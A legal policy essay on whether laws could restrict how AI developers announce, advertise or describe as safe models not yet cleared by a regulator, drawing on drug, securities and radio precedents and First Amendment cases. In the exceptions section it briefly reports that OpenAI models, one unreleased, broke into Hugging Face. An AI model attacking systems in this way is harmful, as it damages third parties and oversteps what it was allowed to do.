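Two drug cases show how much depends on whether the sale is legal. Pharmacists can mix, or "compound", a drug for a patient with unusual needs without the usual approval. Oklahoma State University's *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center (2002)* explains that the FDA worried some pharmacies were using this exemption to manufacture drugs on a large scale. Congress responded by banning advertisements for compounded drugs.

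The Supreme Court struck down the ban on advertising compounded drugs by 5 votes to 4, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center (2002)*. The government could have limited large-scale production directly, for example by capping the quantity a pharmacy sold. Drug Topics' *Despite Supreme Court ruling compounding questions remain* quotes Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's concern that the ban would stop honest pharmacists from telling doctors about drugs their patients might need. The dissenters worried that advertising would lead people to demand untested drugs they did not need. An uncleared AI model is in much the same position today as a compounded drug was then, because a company may sell it even though nobody has approved it.

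In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a salesman who had promoted an approved narcolepsy drug for other conditions. Doctors could lawfully prescribe it for those conditions, so the court held that the government could not prosecute him merely for promoting it truthfully. The ban on promoting investigational drugs remains largely intact, because the decision does not protect a company that promotes a drug no one may sell. A similar ruling on AI could protect a developer that advertised a cleared model for a use the reviewers had not examined.

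### Whether prior restraint rules apply to advertising

In a footnote to *Central Hudson*, the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that New York could have reviewed advertising campaigns before they ran. The Court said commercial speech is so "sturdy" that the usual doctrine of prior restraint "may not apply to it". Companies have a strong financial reason to advertise, so a cautious rule is unlikely to silence them permanently. They also know their products well enough to check their claims.

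This gives some support to a law requiring developers to submit sales material for review, but the remark was tentative, and the Court did not need it to decide the case. In the same footnote, the Court noted that advance screening of other speech can be lawful if it has adequate procedural safeguards. In 1998 a federal appeals court required such safeguards for bus advertisements in which New York magazine joked about the city's mayor, without deciding that the advertisements were purely commercial. A regulator that reviewed AI advertisements would be wise to work to a short deadline and allow a quick appeal. The footnote does not support holding back a public warning, because a warning is not an advertisement.

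### Securities rules and required notices

Securities law limits what a company may say before it registers its shares, and American courts have long accepted such limits. In a 1978 case about lawyers soliciting clients, the Supreme Court named the exchange of information about securities as an example of speech the government can regulate. The Court appears never to have directly tested the ban on offering shares before registration against the modern rules for commercial speech. However, selling unregistered shares to the public is generally illegal, which helps to justify the ban.

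Congress could not rely on this tradition to defend a rule on announcing AI models, because such a rule would have no history. In *Chiles*, Colorado argued that the histories of medical licensing, informed consent and malpractice law together supported a broader power over what counsellors say. The Court rejected that argument and noted that states had begun licensing counsellors only in 1976.

Lawmakers have more freedom to require a factual notice than to ban a statement. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to mention the costs. A disclosure rule like this only has to be reasonably related to preventing deception, as long as the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not excessive.

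A required notice can still fail in court. In 2018 the Supreme Court considered a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centres state in their advertisements that they were unlicensed. The notice was 29 words long, and in some places a centre had to print it in up to 13 languages. The Court found this unduly burdensome and thought the state had not shown a real need for it. A notice reading "The government has not cleared this model" is shorter and easier to defend, especially on a page where customers can order the model. "This model may be dangerous" is riskier because the developer may disagree.

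In the most relevant recent ruling on AI, in March 2026, a federal judge considered a challenge by xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, to a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports that the judge treated the summary as commercial speech even though it proposes no sale, because customers can use it to choose between models. The same reasoning would support a notice about clearance, and it might also help a government argue that benchmark results are commercial speech.

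The ruling was preliminary, and Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state disclosure rules may still violate the First Amendment. FIRE (2026), a free speech group, objects to laws that force people to label lawful AI-generated expression. That objection is weaker against a notice on a developer's own sales page, because the notice does not change anything the model or its users produce.

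### Preapproval as a restraint on speech

Some critics think that requiring clearance before release would violate free speech. Castro makes this argument in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He compares AI models to software and publishing, not to drugs, and points out that the United States normally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission. He adds that even the narrow rule requiring former security officials to submit their books for review has led to years of disputes. He cites no court decision that treats releasing an AI model as publishing.

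Mark and Scher, writing before Castro, give the fullest answer to this kind of objection. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also argue that a licensing system would target dangerous behaviour, such as helping to make a biological weapon, not opinions. They accept that a court might disagree, because safety testing involves examining the text a model produces. In that case, the government could still try to satisfy strict scrutiny.

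Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues instead that people have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design safeguards. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

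The suspension of Claude Fable 5 made the dispute less theoretical. The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026) called the export controls a prior restraint or a licensing system for "expressive systems". TheZvi's earlier *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* had accepted the term "prior restraint" but supported a narrow version, limited to the leading developers' largest models, with formal procedures that officials could not easily abuse.

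If Castro is right, a court might strike down the clearance requirement, and a ban on offers would lose its best defence. If Mark and Scher are right, the requirement could survive, but their reasoning would not justify a ban on announcements, because a developer writes an announcement for people to read, which makes it speech even if the model is not.

The Cato Institute (2026) warns that officials could use preapproval to punish companies they dislike, and one court case suggests the danger is real. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin blocked the label on 26 March 2026. *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (Brown, 2026) quotes her finding that officials seemed to want to make an example of the company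 for its public stance.

Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* cautions that the government may appeal and that a court in Washington, D.C., may rule the opposite way in a related case. Still, a judge who had seen officials punish a developer for its public statements would have reason to distrust a law that let officials decide when developers may speak.

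Castro also expects that the government might impose limits through contracts instead of regulation. A developer that agreed to keep quiet in return for a contract or early access to classified tests would find the limit harder to challenge. But the government cannot use a contract to control speech unrelated to the work.

### The four restrictions ranked by legal risk

No court appears to have ruled on a ban on announcing AI models, so this ranking is a judgement based on the cases above. It lists the restrictions from most to least likely to fail, assuming that the law forbids releasing a model before clearance.

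| Restriction before clearance | Legal risk if early release is illegal | Legal risk under present federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Full silence | Very high | Very high |
| Ban on naming a date | High | High |
| Ban on offers and safety claims | Low for immediate offers, moderate for conditional orders, high for true safety claims | High |
| Required notice | Low | Low, if the notice does not imply that clearance is compulsory |

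A rule requiring full silence carries the most legal risk because it would cover public warnings and comments on policy as well as advertisements. It would also hide the government's own decisions, since a company could not reveal that officials were holding up its model. In *Central Hudson*, the Supreme Court said it reviews complete bans on commercial speech with special care partly for this reason.

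A ban on announcing a launch date would be easier to defend because it restricts very little speech. But a launch date is usually true information about a lawful plan, and drug companies and companies selling shares are allowed to announce one. The government would have to show that public dates lead to worse testing, and the evidence from OpenAI's launches is weak. The government would have a better chance with a ban that applied only during an official review, though a court might ask why a review of fixed length needed that protection.

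The ban on offers and safety claims would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if Congress separated its two parts. A rule that lets a developer call its model dangerous but not safe favours one opinion over another. The Court described that kind of discrimination as especially serious in *Chiles* and objected to it in a law about marketing in *Sorrell*. The government could defend the rule by arguing that safety claims made before testing ends tend to mislead customers, but it would need evidence. Requiring a developer to publish its test results beside any safety claim would carry less legal risk.

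Under present law, the ban on offers would probably be harder to defend in court than the ban on dates. It would stop a company from advertising a product it may lawfully sell, much as Congress did with compounded drugs, and it could last indefinitely if no official gave clearance.

### Commercial expression in Europe

European law gives governments more room to restrict speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects commercial expression but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for aims such as public safety or health. The European Court of Human Rights allows prior restraints but examines them very carefully. It usually leaves national authorities more discretion over advertising than over political speech.

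The EU's Court of Justice has accepted limits even on accurate advertising. In 2015 it upheld rules that prevented a French company from presenting its mineral water as low in salt. The claim could mislead people even if the company's figure for table salt was correct, because the water contained sodium in another form. An EU ban on safety claims for uncleared AI models would therefore have a better chance of surviving a free speech challenge than an American one.

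Requiring full silence would still be hard to defend. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), Swiss courts had forbidden a researcher to claim that microwaved food was a health hazard, after the appliance industry complained. The European Court of Human Rights found that this violated his freedom of expression because he was contributing to a public debate about health. Unlike Hertel, who had no commercial interest in microwave ovens, OpenAI had one in Astra, but its August warning also concerned a public danger.

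## What the precedents share, and how a rule for AI could be written

Other fields limit early statements in very different ways. The table includes airliners as a contrast, because their makers may advertise and sell them freely before certification.

| Field | Limits on speech and sales | Still allowed | What ends the limits | Who decides | Penalty | Harm feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs (US) | Promotion, including claims that the drug is safe or works; sales | Reporting trial results, even in newspapers | Approval | The FDA | Warning letters; supplying the drug can become an offence | Patients trust an unproven drug |
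| Medical devices similar to existing ones (US) | Taking orders | Advertising and display | Clearance | The FDA | As for drugs | Buyers commit to a device that may never arrive |
| First sales of shares (US) | Offers before filing; binding sales until the registration takes effect | A short notice of the sale; ordinary product news | Filing, then the SEC's declaration | The company, then the SEC | Delay, refunds, fines | Investors buy before reading about the risks |
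| Radio devices (US) | Advertising without a notice; delivery to users | Advertising with a notice; conditional orders | Authorisation | An outside certifier, or the maker for some devices | Fines | Interference and injury |
| Pesticides (US) | Advertisements for unregistered products or uses | Probably, news of a product in development | Registration | The EPA | Fines, orders to stop sales | Unsafe use |
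| Connected products at EU trade fairs | Display without a sign | Display with a sign | Compliance | Usually the maker | Fines | Insecure products |
| Airliners (US) | None | Advertising and orders | Nothing to end | The FAA, for the aircraft only | None for early sales | Crashes |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Methods and key details | The main result | A favourable second review | An advisory board, the funder and the journals | None, since the advice was not binding | Someone makes the virus |
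| Software flaws (Project Zero) | Technical details | A notice that a flaw exists | A deadline, now 90 days | The researchers | None | Attacks before a repair |

### Offers, clearance and labels

Most of these rules limit offers and claims but let a company say that its product exists. A drug company can announce a trial, and a phone maker can show a prototype if it displays a notice beside it. Share offerings are a partial exception, because even an optimistic remark about growth can count as an offer if the company makes it before filing. However, Rule 135 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Notice of proposed registered offerings*, lets the company announce the planned sale in a short notice that states it is not an offer. Software flaws used to be a clearer exception, but Project Zero now announces within about a week that a flaw exists. A rule requiring full silence about AI models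 would be stricter than nearly every rule in the table.

Most of the rules also depend on compulsory clearance. The FDA can forbid a company to promote an experimental drug because nobody may sell that drug yet. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Déjà Vu All Over Again*, a law firm's note on an FDA letter, contrasts this with promoting an approved drug for unapproved uses, which remains a difficult legal issue for the agency. The rules for shares, bird flu research and software flaws are exceptions. The ban on offering shares ends when the company files, before the SEC finishes its review. The bird flu board could only advise, and Project Zero discloses software flaws on a set schedule.

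American law has no compulsory clearance for AI, and creating one would take a lot of work. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined a regulatory framework that OpenAI had proposed to policymakers. OpenAI gave much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models.

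Several rules that once required silence have moved towards allowing disclosure with a label or a filing. The SEC loosened its limits in 2005, and the FCC allowed advertisements with a notice, and later conditional orders from consumers. Companies asked for much of this change, which makes it weaker evidence for disclosure. Some recent changes go the other way. The FCC has proposed an outright ban on marketing equipment it considers a threat to national security, and the American government now refuses to fund the most dangerous virus experiments. Supporters of an AI rule would put frontier models in the same category as this equipment and these experiments.

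Nobody wrote any of these rules to slow a race between companies, so the case for using one that way has to rest on other evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that developers often cut short their planned safety evaluations when competitors announce a breakthrough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. People in the experiment chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and falling behind led them to take more risks. But a company that hears nothing about its rivals may also think it is behind. Unlike companies, the players also had no customers or reputation to lose and no regulators to answer to.

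No lawmaker, company or researcher appears to have proposed a law against announcing AI models before they are cleared. Schuett and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they asked experts about a voluntary norm against hype. Kokotajlo and Ball, by contrast, proposed a duty to disclose capabilities during development. Their plan, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, would not force companies to reveal proprietary details. Anyone drafting an announcement rule would therefore have to borrow from other fields.

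### Which models and speakers to cover

A developer must be able to tell whether the rule covers its model before announcing it. The executive order of June 2026 would be a poor basis for deciding which models are covered because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, it contains no public definition of a "covered frontier model". A company could ask officials, but the public could not check their answer. A threshold based on training computation, like the EU's, is a cruder test, but it is public.

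Developers may also keep their most capable models to themselves. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly answered the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One predicted that a developer would train a large model, never release it, and use it to produce cheaper models for customers. Clearance should therefore apply only to the model the reviewer tested. Otherwise, a developer could use the clearance of a cheaper model to publicly call the large one safe, even though no reviewer had examined it.

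An AI rule could follow the American drug rule and cover the developer, people the developer pays, and customers in a limited preview who speak at the developer's request. It should not cover journalists or independent reviewers.

Foreign developers are harder to cover. An American law could stop a foreign company from taking orders from Americans, but could hardly stop it from publishing benchmark scores at home. A ban on offers would therefore apply equally to American and foreign developers in the American market, while a ban on all announcements would mostly bind American developers, who would still feel pressure whenever a foreign rival announced a strong model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a similar problem with restricting release. A state agency or a well-funded competitor may steal a model or use a comparable foreign one, so the restriction can delay defenders more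 than the attackers it is aimed at.

### What counts as an announcement

The test for an offer of shares would be too broad for AI. According to Pillsbury's *SEC Adopts Rule 163B Permitting All Issuers to Test the Waters*, it covers any communication meant to stimulate market interest, which AI developers nearly always want to do. A list of acts would be clearer, and could include taking orders, opening a waiting list, publishing a price, naming a launch date and calling the model safe.

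Safety claims need the most careful definition. Lawmakers could borrow the drug rule's distinction between results and conclusions. For AI, "the model refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in this test" would be a result, and "the model is safe to use" would be a conclusion. Developers could still publish only their best results, so the rule should require them to report every test they ran for the same risk.

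A developer can announce and release an open-weight model in one step by uploading a file. A ban on offers may not apply, since there may be no price, order or customer. Lawmakers would have to treat the upload as a release and require clearance beforehand. Someone else may then alter the model and promote it under a new name, so the rule would also need to cover anyone who substantially modifies a model.

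A developer's reply to a leak may count as an announcement, even though the leak itself does not. Rule 135 lets a company correct inaccurate reports about a share offering if it says no more than the correction requires. A slightly wider provision for AI would have allowed Anthropic to confirm that the leaked draft about Claude Mythos Preview was genuine, but not to add that the model was the most capable it had built. To stop companies from leaking drafts to "correct" them, the law should treat a deliberate leak as an announcement.

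### What ends the restriction

A ban on offering a model should lift only for the customers the model has been cleared for. If a reviewer clears a model only for a limited preview, the developer could offer it to those users and nobody else. The radio rules in the eCFR already work somewhat like this. A company may sell unauthorised "evaluation kits" to product developers, software developers and system integrators, with a notice that the kit is not a finished product. Aspen Digital wants public rules on who can get early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. Under such rules, a hospital or small software company could apply for access even if the developer was not yet allowed to advertise.

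Frequent model updates would strain any clearance system. If a developer updates its model every 21 days and each review takes 30, each version is replaced before its review ends. A 2025 proposal by Anthropic would require a system card for each new model, and for an existing model when the developer adds a substantial new capability. A clearance rule could avoid the backlog by using the same triggers, so that a cleared model would need another review only when it gained a substantial new capability.

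Someone would still have to decide which changes are substantial. A fixed set of tests for dangerous capabilities and for obedience to instructions would guide that decision better than the model's name or the developer's description. Models with open weights need a separate rule, since a developer cannot add a safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded.

### A time limit on the reviewer

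The reviewer needs a deadline, because an American court would probably reject a limit on speech that could last indefinitely. But if the company could automatically release the model once the reviewer missed the deadline, a dangerous model could reach customers, as thalidomide could have in the United States in 1960.

Lawmakers can avoid this by setting separate rules for talking about a model and releasing it. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the developer could talk about the model, adding that the review was unfinished, but could not release it. The public would learn of the delay, and the reviewer would have to explain it. Separate rules matter most for open-weight models, because a release allowed by default after a missed deadline could not be undone.

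A short deadline also makes sense because the longer a review lasts, the more likely it is that the model leaks or a foreign developer announces something similar. After that, delaying the announcement protects very little.

### Exceptions

A developer must be free to report an incident even if the report reveals an unannounced model. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and Hugging Face needed to know what had attacked it. The rule should also exempt employees who report dangers to officials, or who speak publicly after officials fail to act. Otherwise a company could use the rule to silence the people best placed to expose a problem.

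Lawmakers could copy the drug rule's exception for scientific findings. The exception should cover a paper that describes its methods and failures, but not an invitation to customers on the same page. A limited notice modelled on Rule 135 would be enough for investors.

Warnings to defenders have to be fast. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* lets a drug's sponsor ask the FDA to waive a requirement, by telephone in an emergency. An AI developer could similarly telephone its regulator and publish a warning the next day unless the regulator objected. The warning could describe the danger and tell defenders what to do, but could not include prices or a waiting list.

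Speed matters because repairs take time, however capable the model is. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of Mythos Preview as a game between a defender and an attacker, and assumes that a more capable model does not get repairs to users any faster. In this game, attacks intensify and the defender is no better off if both sides get the new model at once, but if the defender gets it first, repairs can begin before the attacker is ready. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* adds that early access gives defenders a head start only if they install their protection before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the public release.

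### One model under four restrictions

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and starts using it internally on 15 March. It finishes safety testing and submits the model to an outside regulator on 1 May. The regulator clears the model on 1 June, and customers get it on 8 June. The law forbids earlier release, and the speech rule has no exceptions. Nothing leaks, and the developer says as much as it legally can.

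| Date | Full silence | Ban on offers and safety claims | Ban on naming a date | Required notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, training ends | Nothing | The model exists and may come out in June | The model exists, and customers can join a waiting list | All of this, plus a notice that nobody has cleared the model |
| 15 March, internal use starts | Nothing | Staff are using it, and these are its early scores | The same, plus prices | The same, plus prices and the notice |
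| 1 May, tests end | Nothing | The test results, and a planned release on 8 June | The test results, and the developer's view that the model is safe | All of this, plus the notice |
| 1 June, clearance | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything, without the notice |
| 8 June, release | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything, without the notice |

The restrictions also change what other people know before clearance.

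| Restriction | The public | Rivals | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full silence | Nothing until 1 June | Only gossip until 1 June | Nothing until 1 May |
| Ban on offers and safety claims | That the model exists from 1 March, its scores from 15 March and its test results from 1 May | The same, so they can see how far behind they are | The same, plus the developer's full file from 1 May |
| Ban on naming a date | The same, plus prices and the developer's view of its safety, but no date until 1 June | The same, so they have to guess when to launch | The same, plus the file, with no public date to hurry the review |
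| Required notice | All of this and the date, and that nobody has cleared the model | The same, including a date to beat | The same, plus the file, while customers wait for 8 June |

Under full silence, the developer's staff use the model for 47 days before the regulator hears of it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends that labs test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. This developer finishes testing well after that point, and none of the four restrictions would make it test sooner.

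Suppose that on 20 April the tests show that the model can break into software used by hospitals. Under full silence, hospitals would hear about it on 1 June, a week before the release. They could have seven weeks' notice under any of the other restrictions, or with an exception for warnings. If the review ran a month late, full silence would last another month, and nobody outside would know why.

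Full silence would also hide the developer's progress from rivals for 92 days. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that have agreed to slow down, and assumes that rivals see a new capability only after a lag. A longer lag lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. The lag in the model also postpones profits and danger, which a rule about speech would not do, but the result is still a concern for anyone who wants developers both to stay silent and to agree on a slower pace.

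### Other ways to reduce the same harms

A private notice to the regulator would close the 47-day gap. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearinghouse through which developers, government agencies and other companies would share early information about capabilities that could help attackers or defenders. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends that Congress give this job to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Developers would have to report their test results to the bureau.

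Companies may withhold information if they expect a report to lead to a lawsuit, so IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests legal protection for developers that report. In a voluntary scheme, developers could also pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they took part in good faith. But a private notice would not slow a race or relieve the pressure of a launch date, and it would help hospitals only if the government passed the information on.

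A ban on naming a release date could apply only during the official review, from 1 May to 1 June in the example. This would burden the developer very little, but the ban would start after the company's own tests, where a promised date can do the most harm. Starting the ban on 1 March would cover those tests, but it would then last three times as long and be harder to defend in court.

Lawmakers could instead require developers to publish a system card when they first announce a model's capabilities. California requires a report by the day of release, and Anthropic's 2025 proposal also ties the card to deployment. Under a rule tied to the announcement, the hypothetical developer could say in March that its model existed, but could not publish its scores until about 1 May, when its safety results would be ready. Combined with a private notice to the regulator in March, this rule would inform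 both the regulator and the public without permanently banning any announcement.

The main danger is that the developer would rush the system card because its sales staff would be waiting for it. The developer could list the tests it had not finished and publish a full version of the card by a fixed date. Warnings would need an exemption, because a developer may have to publish a warning before the system card is ready. For example, OpenAI published its August warning about GPT-6 Astra nearly four weeks before it released the model.

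Penalties for false safety claims would not restrict true statements. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company that can raise $40 billion in one funding round, so a law might also require the developer to print the false claim and its correction in the system card, much as Google had to reprint its founders' interview in its prospectus. But no rule against false claims would change how competitors react to accurate benchmark scores.
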